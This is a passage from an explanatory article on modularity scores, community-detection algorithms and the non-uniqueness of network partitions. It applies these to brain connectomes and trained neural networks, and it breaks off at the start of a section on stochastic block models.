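# Modularity measures and the non-uniqueness of network partitions in brains and neural networks

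## How a network is divided into modules and how a division is scored

Community detection sorts the members of a network, called nodes, into groups with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them. The connections are called edges, and each group is called a module or, by many authors, a community. Researchers have used the method on friendships, protein interactions, web pages, maps of the brain and trained artificial neural networks. Most of them score their divisions with a quantity called modularity, which dates from 2004. Modularity remains central to the field, according to *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (Pozo Montaño and Taboh, 2026), and *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda, 2023) puts the number of peer-reviewed studies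 that rely on modularity algorithms in the tens of thousands.

Such an algorithm outputs a list of modules. If it lists twelve, does the brain or neural network have twelve modules in the way that a hand has five fingers? The answer matters outside network science because people cite such results as evidence that a system contains many specialized parts, each with its own function, and some theories of consciousness require such parts.

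Saying that a network has twelve modules involves three claims. The first is that the network has modules at all, meaning that more of its edges fall within groups than chance would produce. The second is that certain nodes belong together and apart from others. The third is that there are twelve modules, not six or thirty. Evidence for one claim need not be evidence for the others. For example, two analyses of the same network may both show that it has modules and that two particular nodes share one, but one analysis may find eight modules and the other eleven.

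### Brains and neural networks as graphs

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes connected by edges, which may have weights that give the strength of each connection. A node's degree is the number of its edges or, in a weighted graph, their total weight. A partition puts every node in exactly one group, even if the node is closely connected to two.

In a human brain network, the nodes are usually regions from an anatomical atlas. An edge can represent the nerve fibres that a scan traces between two regions (structural connectivity) or a statistical relation between their activity (functional connectivity). *Dissociated brain functional connectivity of fast versus slow frequencies underlying individual differences* computes modularity for both, using structural networks from diffusion imaging and functional networks from magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Nodes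 can also be single neurons, such as those of the mouse visual cortex in *Stimulus type shapes the topology of cellular functional networks*.

A trained neural network already has units and numerical weights, but turning it into a graph still takes some decisions. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) treats each neuron of a simple layered network as a node, draws edges between neurons in adjacent layers, and weights each edge by the absolute value of the learned weight. A connection that strongly suppresses the next neuron therefore counts the same as one that strongly excites it. The graph omits biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, each node is a whole channel, and the weight of an edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that link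 them. The graph contains no information about the data or the neurons' activity.

### Modularity

Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed modularity to solve a problem with their own algorithm. The algorithm removed edges one at a time, so that the network fell apart into smaller and smaller pieces, and the result was a tree of possible divisions with the whole network at the top and single nodes at the bottom. They needed a rule for where to cut the tree. In the notation of Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, their score is

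Q = Σ [eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)²]

where the sum runs over the groups, m is the number of edges in the network, eᵢ is the number of edges with both ends in group i, and dᵢ is the total degree of the nodes in group i.

The term eᵢ/m is the share of all edges that lie inside group i. The sum of these shares over all groups is useless as a score on its own, because putting every node in a single group gives the maximum of 1.

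The term (dᵢ/2m)² is the share of edges expected to fall inside group i by chance. This chance level comes from a null model, a network made by cutting every edge in the middle, which leaves 2m loose ends, and rejoining the ends in random pairs. Each node keeps its degree. A fraction dᵢ/2m of the loose ends belongs to group i, so the chance that a new edge has both ends in the group is about (dᵢ/2m)². Newman (2016) explains in *Community detection in networks* that a simpler null model, which scatters edges evenly over all pairs of nodes, works poorly because nodes with many edges are far more likely to share one than nodes with few.

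Q is therefore the share of edges inside groups minus the share expected under the null model. It is 0 when the groups contain no more edges than expected by chance. Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

Two triangles joined by a single edge make a convenient test case, with six nodes and seven edges. The two nodes at the ends of the joining edge have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2, for a total degree of 14. If each triangle is a group, each group contains three of the seven edges and half of the total degree, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, and Q = 0.357. If all six nodes are in one group, every edge is inside it, but this is also true under the null model, so Q = 0. If each node is its own group, Q is negative because no edges fall within groups, while the expected number under the null model is above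 zero because a node can connect to itself.

| Partition of the two triangles | Share of edges inside | Expected share | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes in one group | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| One group per triangle | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| One bridging node moved to the other triangle | 0.714 | 0.592 | 0.122 |
| Six single nodes | 0 | 0.173 | −0.173 |

A positive Q does not by itself show that a network is modular. Newman and Girvan note that their algorithms return some division even for completely random networks, and Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*, say the same of clustering procedures in general. The null model describes an average, whereas a search for the best partition exploits chance concentrations of edges in a particular network, so the best partition of a random network also has a Q above 0. Evidence of modular structure requires comparing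 the real network's highest Q with the highest Q of random networks, for which Reichardt and Bornholdt calculated expected values.

They also gave the formula an adjustable setting. In the form now in common use,

Q(γ) = Σ [eᵢ/m − γ(dᵢ/2m)²]

where γ is the resolution parameter. At γ = 1 this is the original score. A smaller γ reduces the deduction for expected edges and so favours fewer, larger groups, and a larger γ favours more and smaller ones. On the two triangles one can work out the effect exactly. Below γ = 0.286 the best partition is a single group. From there up to 2.33 it is the two triangles. Between 2.33 and 3.5 it has four groups, with each bridging node on its own and the outer pair of each triangle together, and above 3.5 every node stands alone. So one graph yields one, two, four or six modules.

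Newman and Girvan offered Q as an "objective metric for choosing the number of communities". Once γ is in the formula, that number depends on γ as well as on the network, and Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks: A user guide*, see no way to choose the proper value in advance without already knowing how large the modules are. Leaving γ at 1 does not solve the problem, because maximizing Q then tends to merge small modules in large networks, an effect known as the resolution limit. Brain researchers differ in how they set γ. *Efficient coding in the economics of human brain connectomics* keeps the default of 1, while *The R1-weighted connectome* tries values from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.1.

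### The search for a high score

A network of six nodes has 203 possible partitions, few enough to score them all. A network of ten nodes has 115,975, and one of twenty has more than 50 trillion. These counts, called the Bell numbers, grow faster than exponentially, so listing every partition and picking the best is feasible only for very small networks.

Brandes, Delling and colleagues, in *Maximizing Modularity is hard*, proved that maximising Q is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that did it quickly for every network would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems for which none has been found. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether 3k whole numbers can be sorted into k sets with equal totals. They translate this problem into a graph with k large cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other) and one extra node for each number, with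 as many edges to each clique as the number itself. In the best partition of this graph, each clique is the core of one group, and the extra nodes are spread over the groups to make the total degrees as equal as possible. Q reaches a certain threshold only if the degrees are exactly equal, which requires the sorting problem to have a solution. A fast algorithm for maximising Q would therefore solve the sorting problem quickly too. Meeks and Skerman (2018), in *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph*, report that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a Q within any constant factor of the maximum.

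Small networks can still be solved exactly. Aref and colleagues used a yes-or-no variable for each pair of nodes to record whether the two are in the same group, with constraints to keep the answers consistent. A standard solver on a notebook computer then found the maximum Q for 80 networks, none with more than 2,812 edges. The specialised method in Aref, Chheda and Mostajabdaveh (2022), *Bayan Algorithm*, also finds exact maxima only up to a size limit. For larger networks, researchers use heuristics, which tend to find a high Q but are not guaranteed to find the highest.

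The best known heuristic is the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, introduced and which takes its name from their university town. It begins with every node in a group of its own. It then visits the nodes one after another, computes how much Q would rise if the node moved into the group of each of its neighbours, and makes the move with the largest gain, provided there is a gain at all. For two groups with eᵢⱼ edges between them, joining them changes Q by

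ΔQ = eᵢⱼ/m − 2(dᵢ/2m)(dⱼ/2m)

and since a single node can count as a group, this is enough to follow the algorithm by hand.

The nodes of one triangle are a, b and c, those of the other are d, e and f, and the bridge connects c and d. The nodes are visited in alphabetical order. Node a joins b, which raises Q by 0.102, rather than c, which would raise it by 0.082. Node b stays with a. Node c joins a and b, which raises Q by 0.163, rather than d, which would raise it by 0.051. Joining e or f would raise Q equally for d, so d joins e by the alphabetical tie-break. Node e then moves to f, which is the better partner, and leaves d alone. In the second round, d joins e and f. No single move now raises Q, so the first phase ends.

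In the second phase, the algorithm collapses each group into one node. Edges between groups become weighted edges between the new nodes, and edges inside a group become a loop on the new node. The first phase then repeats on this smaller graph. For the two triangles, the only possible merger would lower Q by 0.357, so the algorithm stops with two modules. On the karate club network, a standard test case that records friendships among 34 club members, the first pass leaves six groups, the second leaves four, and the third changes nothing.

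The result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the order did not significantly affect Q in their preliminary tests. The modules can still differ, because many different partitions can have nearly the same Q (the literature calls this degeneracy). Software commonly shuffles the order at random, so two runs on one brain can return different modules, and researchers must either choose one partition or combine several. *Comparison method for community detection on brain networks from neuroimaging data* reports running the algorithm a hundred times per network and keeping the partition with the highest Q. Runs that tied for the highest Q had identical partitions. The study of mouse neurons made 200 runs and assigned each neuron by a form of voting. *The Relationship Between the Functional Integration and Topological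 Complexity*, which used electrical recordings from the human scalp, made 20 runs, computed a consensus from them, and kept the individual run closest to it.

Louvain can also produce disconnected groups, and running it more times does not fix this. A node that holds two halves of its group together may move to a neighbouring group in which it has more edges. If none of the remaining nodes can then raise Q by moving, the group stays in pieces that are connected only through other groups. The next collapse turns these pieces into a single node that no later step can split. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, examined six large networks and found that up to 16% of the groups were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected, meaning that splitting them would have raised Q. They point out that researchers often assume the nodes of a module in a biological or neurological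 network share a function, an assumption that makes little sense for a disconnected group.

The Leiden algorithm adds a refinement phase between the moving and collapsing phases. Inside each group, it starts again from single nodes and merges them into well-connected subgroups. It chooses mergers at random, favouring those that raise Q more and excluding any that lower it. Each subgroup then becomes a node of the smaller graph. These nodes start out in their old groups, but later rounds can move them separately and so split a bad group. Leiden also saves time in the moving phase by visiting every node once and then returning only to nodes whose neighbourhood has changed. After each round, all groups are connected, and with enough rounds the algorithm settles on a partition in which no subset of a group could move elsewhere and raise Q. This guarantee covers only local changes, so a quite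 different partition may still score higher.

Aref and colleagues knew the true maxima for their 80 networks, so they could check how often heuristics find the best partition. Louvain found it for 18.7% of the networks and Leiden for 36.2%. Combo, the most successful of the eight heuristics they tried, found it for 55%. A partition can score almost as high as the best one and still have a very different number of modules. For a network of Facebook friends, the best partition has 28 modules and a Q of 0.7157714, while Combo returned 13 modules with a Q of 0.7157709. The two partitions still mostly agree about who belongs with whom. Their similarity is 0.949 on an index that equals 1 for identical partitions and is near 0 for unrelated ones.

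### Normalized cut and spectral clustering

Filan and colleagues do not use modularity for neural networks. Their score is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest)/vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ), its volume, is the total degree of its nodes. Each group adds the fraction of its volume that comes from edges leaving the group, so a low n-cut means the groups are well separated. In the triangle example, this fraction is 1/7 for each group, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.286.

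Because this formula has no null model, minimising the n-cut alone would always put the whole network in one module. No edge leaves that module, so its n-cut is exactly 0, the best possible value. The analyst therefore has to fix the number of groups, k, beforehand.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut for a given k is also NP-hard. Spectral clustering avoids this difficulty by giving each node coordinates that can take any value, instead of assigning it outright to one group. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes it in detail. The method uses the graph Laplacian L = D − A, where A is the table of edge weights and D has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If each node i has a number fᵢ, the Laplacian gives the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times (fᵢ − fⱼ)². This sum is small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers,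 and the eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues give the assignments of numbers that keep it small. In a network that falls into k separate pieces, the k smallest eigenvalues are all 0, and one can choose the matching eigenvectors so that each marks the nodes of one piece.

The version that Filan and colleagues use divides each row of the Laplacian by the node's degree, then computes the first k eigenvectors. Each node becomes a point with k coordinates, one from each eigenvector. An algorithm called k-means then sorts these points into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. For the two triangles with k = 2, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node, so it doesn't help separate them. The second, up to scale, is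 1 at the outer nodes of one triangle and 0.59 at its bridging node, and the corresponding values in the other triangle are −1 and −0.59. K-means therefore puts each triangle in its own cluster.

The k-means result can vary by chance because the centres' starting positions are random. Filan and colleagues normally ran k-means from 10 random starts, but they used 100 for large image-recognition networks because the clustering was less stable.

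Filan and colleagues set k, the number of modules, to 12. The procedure would have returned twelve modules from a randomly wired network as well, and they do not present the number as a finding. They measure how low the n-cut of the twelve groups is compared with the n-cut after randomly shuffling the network's weights within each layer. That comparison is evidence about whether the network has modular structure, but not about how many modules it has.

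### How far two partitions differ

Whether particular nodes belong together depends partly on whether different runs, methods or settings group them together. Judging this requires a measure of how much two partitions of the same nodes differ, and two such measures are widely used.

Variation of information counts bits. Pick a node at random and suppose you know its group in partition A. How much more information do you need, on average, to know its group in partition B? Add the same quantity with A and B exchanged:

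VI(A, B) = H(B|A) + H(A|B)

where H(B|A) is the remaining uncertainty about B, given A. The result is 0 for identical partitions and at most log₂ n for n nodes.

The adjusted Rand index measures how similar two partitions are by comparing how they group pairs of nodes. The plain Rand index is the proportion of pairs on which the partitions agree, meaning that both place the two nodes in the same group or both place them in different groups. Any two partitions agree on some pairs by chance, so the adjusted index subtracts the agreement expected between random partitions with the same group sizes. The result is then rescaled so that identical partitions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

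If partition A is the two triangles and partition B is the same except that one bridging node has moved to the other triangle, the variation of information between them is 1 bit, out of a possible 2.58. The plain Rand index is 0.67, because the partitions agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, but the adjusted index is only 0.32. The four-group partition that scores highest when γ is between 2.33 and 3.5 only cuts each triangle in two, yet it is about as far from A as B is, with a variation of information of 0.92 bits and an adjusted Rand index of 0.38. A poor score on either measure can thus come from partitions that cut across one another or from partitions that differ only in how finely they divide the network. The two terms of the variation of information distinguish these cases, because one term is exactly zero whenever one partition subdivides the other, but the adjusted Rand index is a single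 number and does not distinguish them.

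## The view that modules are real parts that algorithms discover

The most straightforward reading of a partition is that the modules were in the network before anyone ran an algorithm, and the algorithm found them. If two runs disagree, at least one of them is mistaken. This view is realism about modules, and many network neuroscientists, who study brains as graphs, write as if they hold it. Meunier, Lambiotte and Bullmore (2010), in *Modular and Hierarchically Modular Organization of Brain Networks*, count the brain among many information-processing systems with a modular organization. Petersen and Sporns (2015), in *Brain Networks and Cognitive Architectures*, think network science gives neuroscience more than "illustrative metaphors". Betzel (2020) gives the boldest summary in *Community detection in network neuroscience*, writing that "wherever neuroscientists search for communities,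 communities tend to appear".

Betzel's article is mostly a guide to the decisions an analyst has to make, and Betzel warns that even the simplest algorithms require many. So a neuroscientist can be confident that the brain has modules and still distrust any particular list of them.

Brain networks have higher modularity scores than comparable random networks, similar modules appear in different people, and the modules resemble groupings that researchers reached by other methods. Realists think the best explanation for these three findings is that the modules are real. They also have an account of why evolution would have produced modules.

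### Scores above chance

In *Hierarchical modularity in human brain functional networks*, Meunier, Lambiotte and colleagues (2010) scanned 18 healthy volunteers who lay still with their eyes closed, using functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They divided each brain into 1,808 small regions of equal size and drew edges between the 8,000 pairs whose activity was most strongly correlated, about 0.5% of all possible pairs. The Louvain algorithm then found partitions with a mean Q of 0.604, compared with 0.303 for random networks with the same numbers of nodes and edges, and the two sets of scores did not overlap.

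These random networks did not have the same degrees as the real ones, so part of the gap could have come from uneven degrees. For one volunteer, Meunier and colleagues also shuffled the original recordings in time and, separately, the connections of the finished network. Both shuffles clearly lowered Q.

Other kinds of data give the same result. *Driving and Driven Architectures of Directed Small-World Human Brain Functional Networks* estimates which regions influence which others and reports a Q of 0.32, with a z-score of 10.8 (the number of standard deviations above the average for random networks). *Single-subject morphological brain networks* connects regions by the similarity of their anatomical shape, without using recordings of activity, and reports a Q of 0.628 and a z-score of 27. A Q of 0.32 is good evidence of modules in the first of these networks but is barely above the Q that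 Meunier and colleagues found in random networks, so raw values mean little by themselves.

Modules also appear to contain smaller modules. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (Bassett and colleagues, 2010) applied Louvain repeatedly to divide each module further in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, human brain networks and a computer chip. The worm and the chip were more modular than expected by chance on four levels. The human brain was so on three levels in a network of nerve fibres and on two in a network from conventional MRI. The matching number of levels in the worm and the chip does not show that the chip's modules are the distinct functional blocks engineers built it from, let alone that the worm's modules are similar blocks.

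### The same modules in different brains

Meunier and colleagues found what they call a reasonable degree of consistency between different people's partitions, which would be unexpected if modules were accidents of one scan or one person's wiring. They compared every pair of volunteers by normalized mutual information (NMI), which measures how much one partition reveals about another, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.57 for the large modules and 0.63 for the small ones inside them.

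They also ran the algorithm 100 times on one brain, changing only the order in which it visited the nodes, and the small modules from different runs matched with an NMI of 0.89. The modules therefore differ much more between people than between runs on the same brain. NMI, unlike the adjusted Rand index, doesn't correct for chance agreement, so 0.63 indicates less similarity than it seems to when many of the groups are small.

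In *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018) separated the variation in functional networks due to the person, the day and the task. Features common to the group and stable features of each individual shaped the networks far more than what people were doing in the scanner. This supports the realist view, because a network that changed with every task would be unlikely to consist of lasting parts. It also means that any single list of modules for "the human brain" is partly an average over people whose networks differ.

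The evidence from other species supports a weaker claim, that nervous systems from fly to human tend to have modules. Betzel cites modules in worms, zebrafish and fruit flies, and in recordings of small populations of neurons. Betzel, Medaglia and Bassett (2018), in *Diversity of meso-scale architecture in human and non-human connectomes*, analysed connectomes, which are maps of the connections in a nervous system, from the fly, mouse, rat, macaque and human. Most of the groups they found were densely connected inside, as modules are by definition, but some formed dense cores with sparsely connected surroundings, and others had more connections to one another than within themselves. A fly has no counterpart to most of the modules in a human cortex, so the comparison cannot confirm any of them individually.

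### Matches with tasks, lesions and genes

A network analysis uses only nodes and edges, so if its modules also fit evidence about what brain regions do, the match is harder to attribute to the algorithm.

Power and colleagues (2011), in *Functional Network Organization of the Human Brain*, built two networks from scans of healthy adults at rest. One had 264 nodes, each meant to be a functional area. The other used the scans' individual volume elements (voxels) as nodes and left out short-distance relationships, which can be measurement artefacts. Many groups of nodes in these networks closely matched known functional systems. Others had no established function, and Power and colleagues suggested some possible functions. A realist can see these groups as discoveries, but the network analysis is the only evidence for them until someone tests the suggested functions.

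Betzel describes the early matches of this kind as surprising, since the volunteers had been given no task. Crossley (2012), in *The cognitive relevance of the community structure of the functional co-activation network*, started from tasks instead. The paper built a network of 638 brain regions from more than 1,600 brain-imaging studies published from 1985 to 2010. Each edge was weighted by the Jaccard index of the two regions' activations, roughly the number of experiments that activated both regions divided by the number that activated at least one. Among the network's modules, an occipital one at the back of the brain was associated with perception tasks, a central one with action, and the default-mode module with emotion. The network also had a "rich club" of hubs, highly connected regions with many connections among themselves.

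Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2015), in *The modular and integrative functional architecture of the human brain*, state the realist claim in its most ambitious form, that "each module executes a discrete cognitive function". They scanned 24 people at rest for an hour each, built networks from the scans with four brain atlases, and added a fifth network from public data. They identified modules with Infomap, an algorithm that looks for groups of nodes in which a random walker moving along the edges tends to stay. With the atlas they chose for their main figures, Infomap found 11 modules.

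To identify functions, Bertolero and colleagues used results from 9,208 experiments with 77 tasks. A statistical model fitted to these results had described each task as a mixture of "cognitive components", each with its own map of likely activity. They assigned each node to the component most likely to activate it and compared this division with the modules. The NMI ranged from 0.41 to 0.60, depending on the network. The average volunteer's own modules matched the group's modules with an NMI of only 0.41, so the fit between modules and functions is good by comparison. It is still far from one-to-one, and even in the main network one module corresponded to two components.

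Bertolero and colleagues then tested whether the modules work independently. If modules depend on one another's processing, a task that engages many functions should give each module more to do. If they are mostly autonomous, the extra work should fall on connector nodes, whose edges are spread over many modules, and activity should not rise at local nodes, whose edges stay mostly within one module. The results matched the second prediction. In tasks that engaged more components, the best-connected connector nodes were more active in all five networks, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.64. For local nodes the correlations were negative. The researchers do not think local activity actually fell, because they measured it relative to the average over all active nodes, which rises when connector nodes become more active.

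The result is consistent with modules being autonomous, but the measure is indirect. It records how often experiments reported a region as active, so it would miss a modest increase in activity in a region they already reported. Bertolero and colleagues also cite evidence that damage to a node in one module weakened functional connectivity only in that module, and that the same held for a second module. Patterns of gene expression follow module boundaries to some extent. These two findings are valuable because neither is based on brain activity in healthy people doing tasks.

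Some modules have more than one function, though. *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity* divides a resting-state network into ten modules and compares them with factors extracted from a large database of studies. Two modules were each specifically associated with a single factor, while another, mostly in the cerebellum, was associated with many.

### Wiring diagrams of the fruit fly

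In human imaging, each node contains a vast number of neurons and each edge is an estimate. *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience* (2025) argues that such coarse data limit how well anyone can identify modules for specific computations or behaviours. Electron microscopy removes this limitation for small animals by showing individual neurons and the synapses between them. The worm has 302 neurons and the fruit fly larva 3,016, while *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* gives 139,255 neurons and about 15.1 million weighted edges for the adult fly's brain. *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience* reports that researchers have found nested modules in the adult fly's central brain that line up with anatomical compartments and pathways.

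The most direct recent test comes from *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), which compares modules in the larva's complete wiring diagram with circuits that biologists already knew: the mushroom body (the insect's learning centre), the lateral horn and the central complex. The modules recover these circuits, but only the mushroom body has a sharp boundary, and module boundaries in this connectome shift with the detection method. The comparison also leaves out most of the brain. The strongly connected core has 2,316 neurons outside the three circuits. The dataset assigns nearly half of them to no particular class, and there is no known circuit to check their modules against.

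*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, released in 2025, describes the first connectome to join an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord. Neurons that control muscles and glands take their main input from sensory cells in the same part of the body. Long-range neurons link these local loops and form modules organized around behaviours. The modules make sense in terms of what the animal does, which looks like strong support for realism. However, single long-range neurons are often in a position to influence several body parts at once, an overlap that any partition of the neurons hides. The paper calls the whole architecture distributed.

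### Why evolution would produce modules

Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that complex systems tend to be "nearly decomposable", meaning that most interactions take place within subsystems and few between them. One part of such a system can improve without breaking the others, which makes it easier for the system to evolve. Meunier and colleagues present their nested brain modules as a case of Simon's idea. Researchers later used simulations to try to show modules evolving.

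Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved circuits of simple logic gates. One goal was to report whether the first two inputs differed from each other *and* the last two did as well. Another goal replaced "and" with "or", so both goals required the same two comparisons. When the goal stayed fixed, evolution usually produced circuits that solved the problem without separate parts. When the goal kept switching, evolution produced circuits with a distinct part for each comparison, and these could adapt to a switch with a few changes.

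Clune and colleagues (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalised connections. Their small neural networks had to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image. Selection for correct answers alone produced networks with little modularity. When selection also penalised connections, many networks split into two parts, one for each half of the image. Bertolero and colleagues take simulations of both kinds as support for a modular brain, since connections use a significant part of an animal's energy. *Network architectures supporting learnability* and *The hourglass organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* both add that penalising connections can produce hierarchy, with modules nested inside one another.

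Betzel lists other possible advantages of modules, including containing the effects of damage and separating fast processes from slow ones. Simulations in *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs* support the second advantage. Networks with more levels of nested modules had a greater diversity of timescales, which was associated with better memory.

These explanations make it unsurprising that brains are modular, but they don't predict which modules a brain should have. Kashtan and Alon, and Clune and colleagues, could check whether each module handled one subproblem because they had designed the subproblems themselves, but nobody has a list of the subproblems for the brain.

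Wiring cost could also explain high modularity scores. If it limits long connections, neighbouring neurons will connect more than distant ones whatever their functions, and clusters of neighbours can then look like modules. The usual null model preserves degrees but ignores distance, so Betzel considers it too lenient for anatomical brain networks. Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks*, changed the method to focus on connections that wiring cost would not predict, and found modules that differed from the standard ones. Wiring cost is therefore a good reason to expect modules, but it also makes it less safe to infer a function from a module.

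### From modular structure to a list of modules

The statement "the brain has twelve modules" contains three claims, and the evidence is very strong for the first, that the brain has modules at all. Brain networks are more modular than random networks in many kinds of data and many species, and the resulting groups fit patterns of task activation. If the brain had no modules, these findings would require many coincidences.

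The evidence is stronger for some modules than for others. *Driving and Driven Architectures of Directed Small-World Human Brain Functional Networks* notes that almost every study of human brain modularity finds a visual module. It also separates limbic and subcortical modules that an earlier study had merged.

The human studies above show little agreement on the number of modules, reporting five, seven, eight, ten and eleven. Some of these counts depend on a convention. Meunier and colleagues, for example, report eight because they count only modules with more than ten nodes, in the volunteer whose brain was most typical of the group. The same brain has 57 modules at the lowest level of the hierarchy. But of the 47 that lie inside its five largest modules, 34 have only two or three nodes, and it is hard to regard each of these as a working part of the brain.

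Realists can reasonably reply that when network analysis, task activation, lesions and gene expression all support the same grouping, the agreement is unlikely to be a shared error, because different methods make different mistakes. Many partitions may fit the connections about equally well, but far fewer will also fit the other evidence. Nesting can explain some of the remaining differences between studies. If the limbic and subcortical modules are two halves of a larger one, a study that reports one module and a study that reports two can both be correct.

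How far this narrows the choice depends on how independent the methods are. Resting-state networks and task maps come largely from the same kind of scanner, which blurs neighbouring regions together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement in the larval fly, where the wiring comes from microscopy and the circuits from earlier biology. Nesting helps only when one partition subdivides the other. Betzel reports that human anatomical modules tend to be compact patches of neighbouring regions, whereas functional modules are often spread over several distant areas, and that the two do not correspond one-to-one. A realist can say that both kinds of module are real, but then there is no single list of the brain's modules for an algorithm to discover.

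## The view that modules must be inferred from a statistical model

Realists treat the modules an algorithm returns as discoveries. The physicist Tiago Peixoto accepts that networks can have modules but thinks the most widely used algorithms are a poor way to discover them, because they cannot distinguish a module from a chance cluster of edges. His *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection* (2021) separates descriptive methods from inferential ones. Descriptive methods look for groups that fit some notion of a good division, such as having many edges within groups and few between them. Inferential methods start from a model of how group membership affects which edges form, then infer which groups, if any, probably shaped the network. Modularity maximisation is descriptive, as is Infomap, which Bertolero and colleagues used to find their 11 brain modules.

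One of Peixoto's examples is a network with 13 hubs of 20 edges each and 230 nodes with a single edge. Its edges come from joining loose ends at random, as in modularity's own null model. The network appears to have 13 modules, each made up of a hub and its satellites, and almost any descriptive method will report them. The modules are real in one sense, since removing 13 edges separates them. But joining the loose ends again at random attaches the satellites to different hubs, so the old partition no longer fits. An inferential method would report a single group, because no division of the nodes affected how the edges were placed.

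Peixoto suggests deciding whether a question needs an inferential method by imagining that the network turns out to be completely random. An inferential method is needed if the conclusions would then lose their value. A chip designer who divides a circuit into blocks with few wires between them could still use the division, because the chip works however the wiring diagram arose. But randomness would seriously weaken a conclusion, drawn from a partition, that the brain contains specialised parts.

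The test is a little less decisive for brains than it first seems, because activity spreads along whatever edges a brain has. Peixoto allows that descriptive methods can find groups of nodes that a spreading process would affect in similar ways. A cluster of neurons that arose by chance can therefore still affect how activity spreads, but its existence is no reason to think that evolution or development built it as a unit, or that other brains will have it.

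### What a high Q does not prove

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, calculated how high the modularity (Q) of random networks can be. In a network of 200 nodes where each pair has a 2% chance of an edge, the average degree is about 4. A random division of such a network into seven equal groups leaves about 8 edges inside each group. But the network typically also has a division with about 36 edges inside each group. The Q of that division is about 0.49, in the middle of the range that Newman and Girvan gave for networks with strong community structure. Any given division is unlikely to have so many internal edges, but there are so many possible divisions that a few do.

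Sparse random networks score higher than dense ones. Guimerà and colleagues give the approximate maximum modularity as (1 − 2/√n)(2/c)^(2/3) for n nodes with average degree c. For a random network with the size and density of the brain networks that Meunier and colleagues studied, this comes to 0.35, not far from the 0.303 they measured. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* gives a different formula, with the maximum proportional to the average of the square roots of the degrees, divided by the average degree, but this maximum also falls as networks become denser.

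A network can score high even without any chance clusters. If n nodes form a ring and each has edges only to its two neighbours, the maximum Q is about 1 − 2/√n. A ring of 10,000 nodes therefore scores 0.98, with 100 modules of 100 consecutive nodes. The module boundaries are arbitrary, because moving them all along by one node gives a different partition with the same score. Guimerà and colleagues also found high modularity in two- and three-dimensional grids. This is a problem for brain research, because neurons connect mostly to nearby neurons.

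Q also rises with the number of modules, even if the modules stay the same. Good and colleagues give the example of a ring of five-node cliques, with one edge between each clique and the next. With one group per clique, Q for k cliques is 10/11 − 1/k, which is 0.71 for 5 cliques, 0.87 for 24 and 0.90 for 100, and levels off at 0.91. Above 22 cliques, merging neighbouring cliques gives a higher Q, and the maximum Q approaches 1 as the ring grows. Good and colleagues show that the maximum generally approaches 1 as modules are added to a sparse network, although in some weighted networks it settles at a lower value. They think this helps to explain why web graphs with tens of millions of pages have a Q of about 0.98, and they warn against comparing Q across networks.

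The usual safeguard is to compare a network's Q with that of random networks, as the brain studies do. Peixoto argues that a significant result rejects the hypothesis that the whole network is random, but does not show that any particular module is real. The example is a random network with a few added edges that turn a handful of nodes into a clique. Its maximum Q is significantly higher than that of purely random networks (p = 0.002), as it should be, because the clique did not arise by chance. The partition with the highest Q captures the clique fairly well, but it also contains seven other modules, all of them spurious.

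This leaves the realist's evidence that brains have modules mostly intact, but it weakens the case for any particular list of modules. Peixoto also maximised modularity in 263 real networks and in randomised copies that kept every node's degree. The number of modules found in a real network correlated strongly with the number found in its randomised copy, even though the copies had no real modules. In *Modularity maximization considered harmful* (2021), Peixoto calls the use of the method in recent research a "red flag", but makes an exception for modules that also have secondary evidence in their favour. The visual module is a good candidate for that exception because it matches task activations and appears in almost every study.

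### The stochastic block model

Most inferential methods use some version of the stochastic block model, which dates from research on social networks in the early 1980s. To generate a network with it, one assigns each of N nodes to one of B groups and chooses a probability p for every pair of groups, including each group paired with itself. Then, for every two nodes, one draws an edge with the probability that belongs to their groups. If b is the partition, bᵢ the group of node i, and A the resulting network, then

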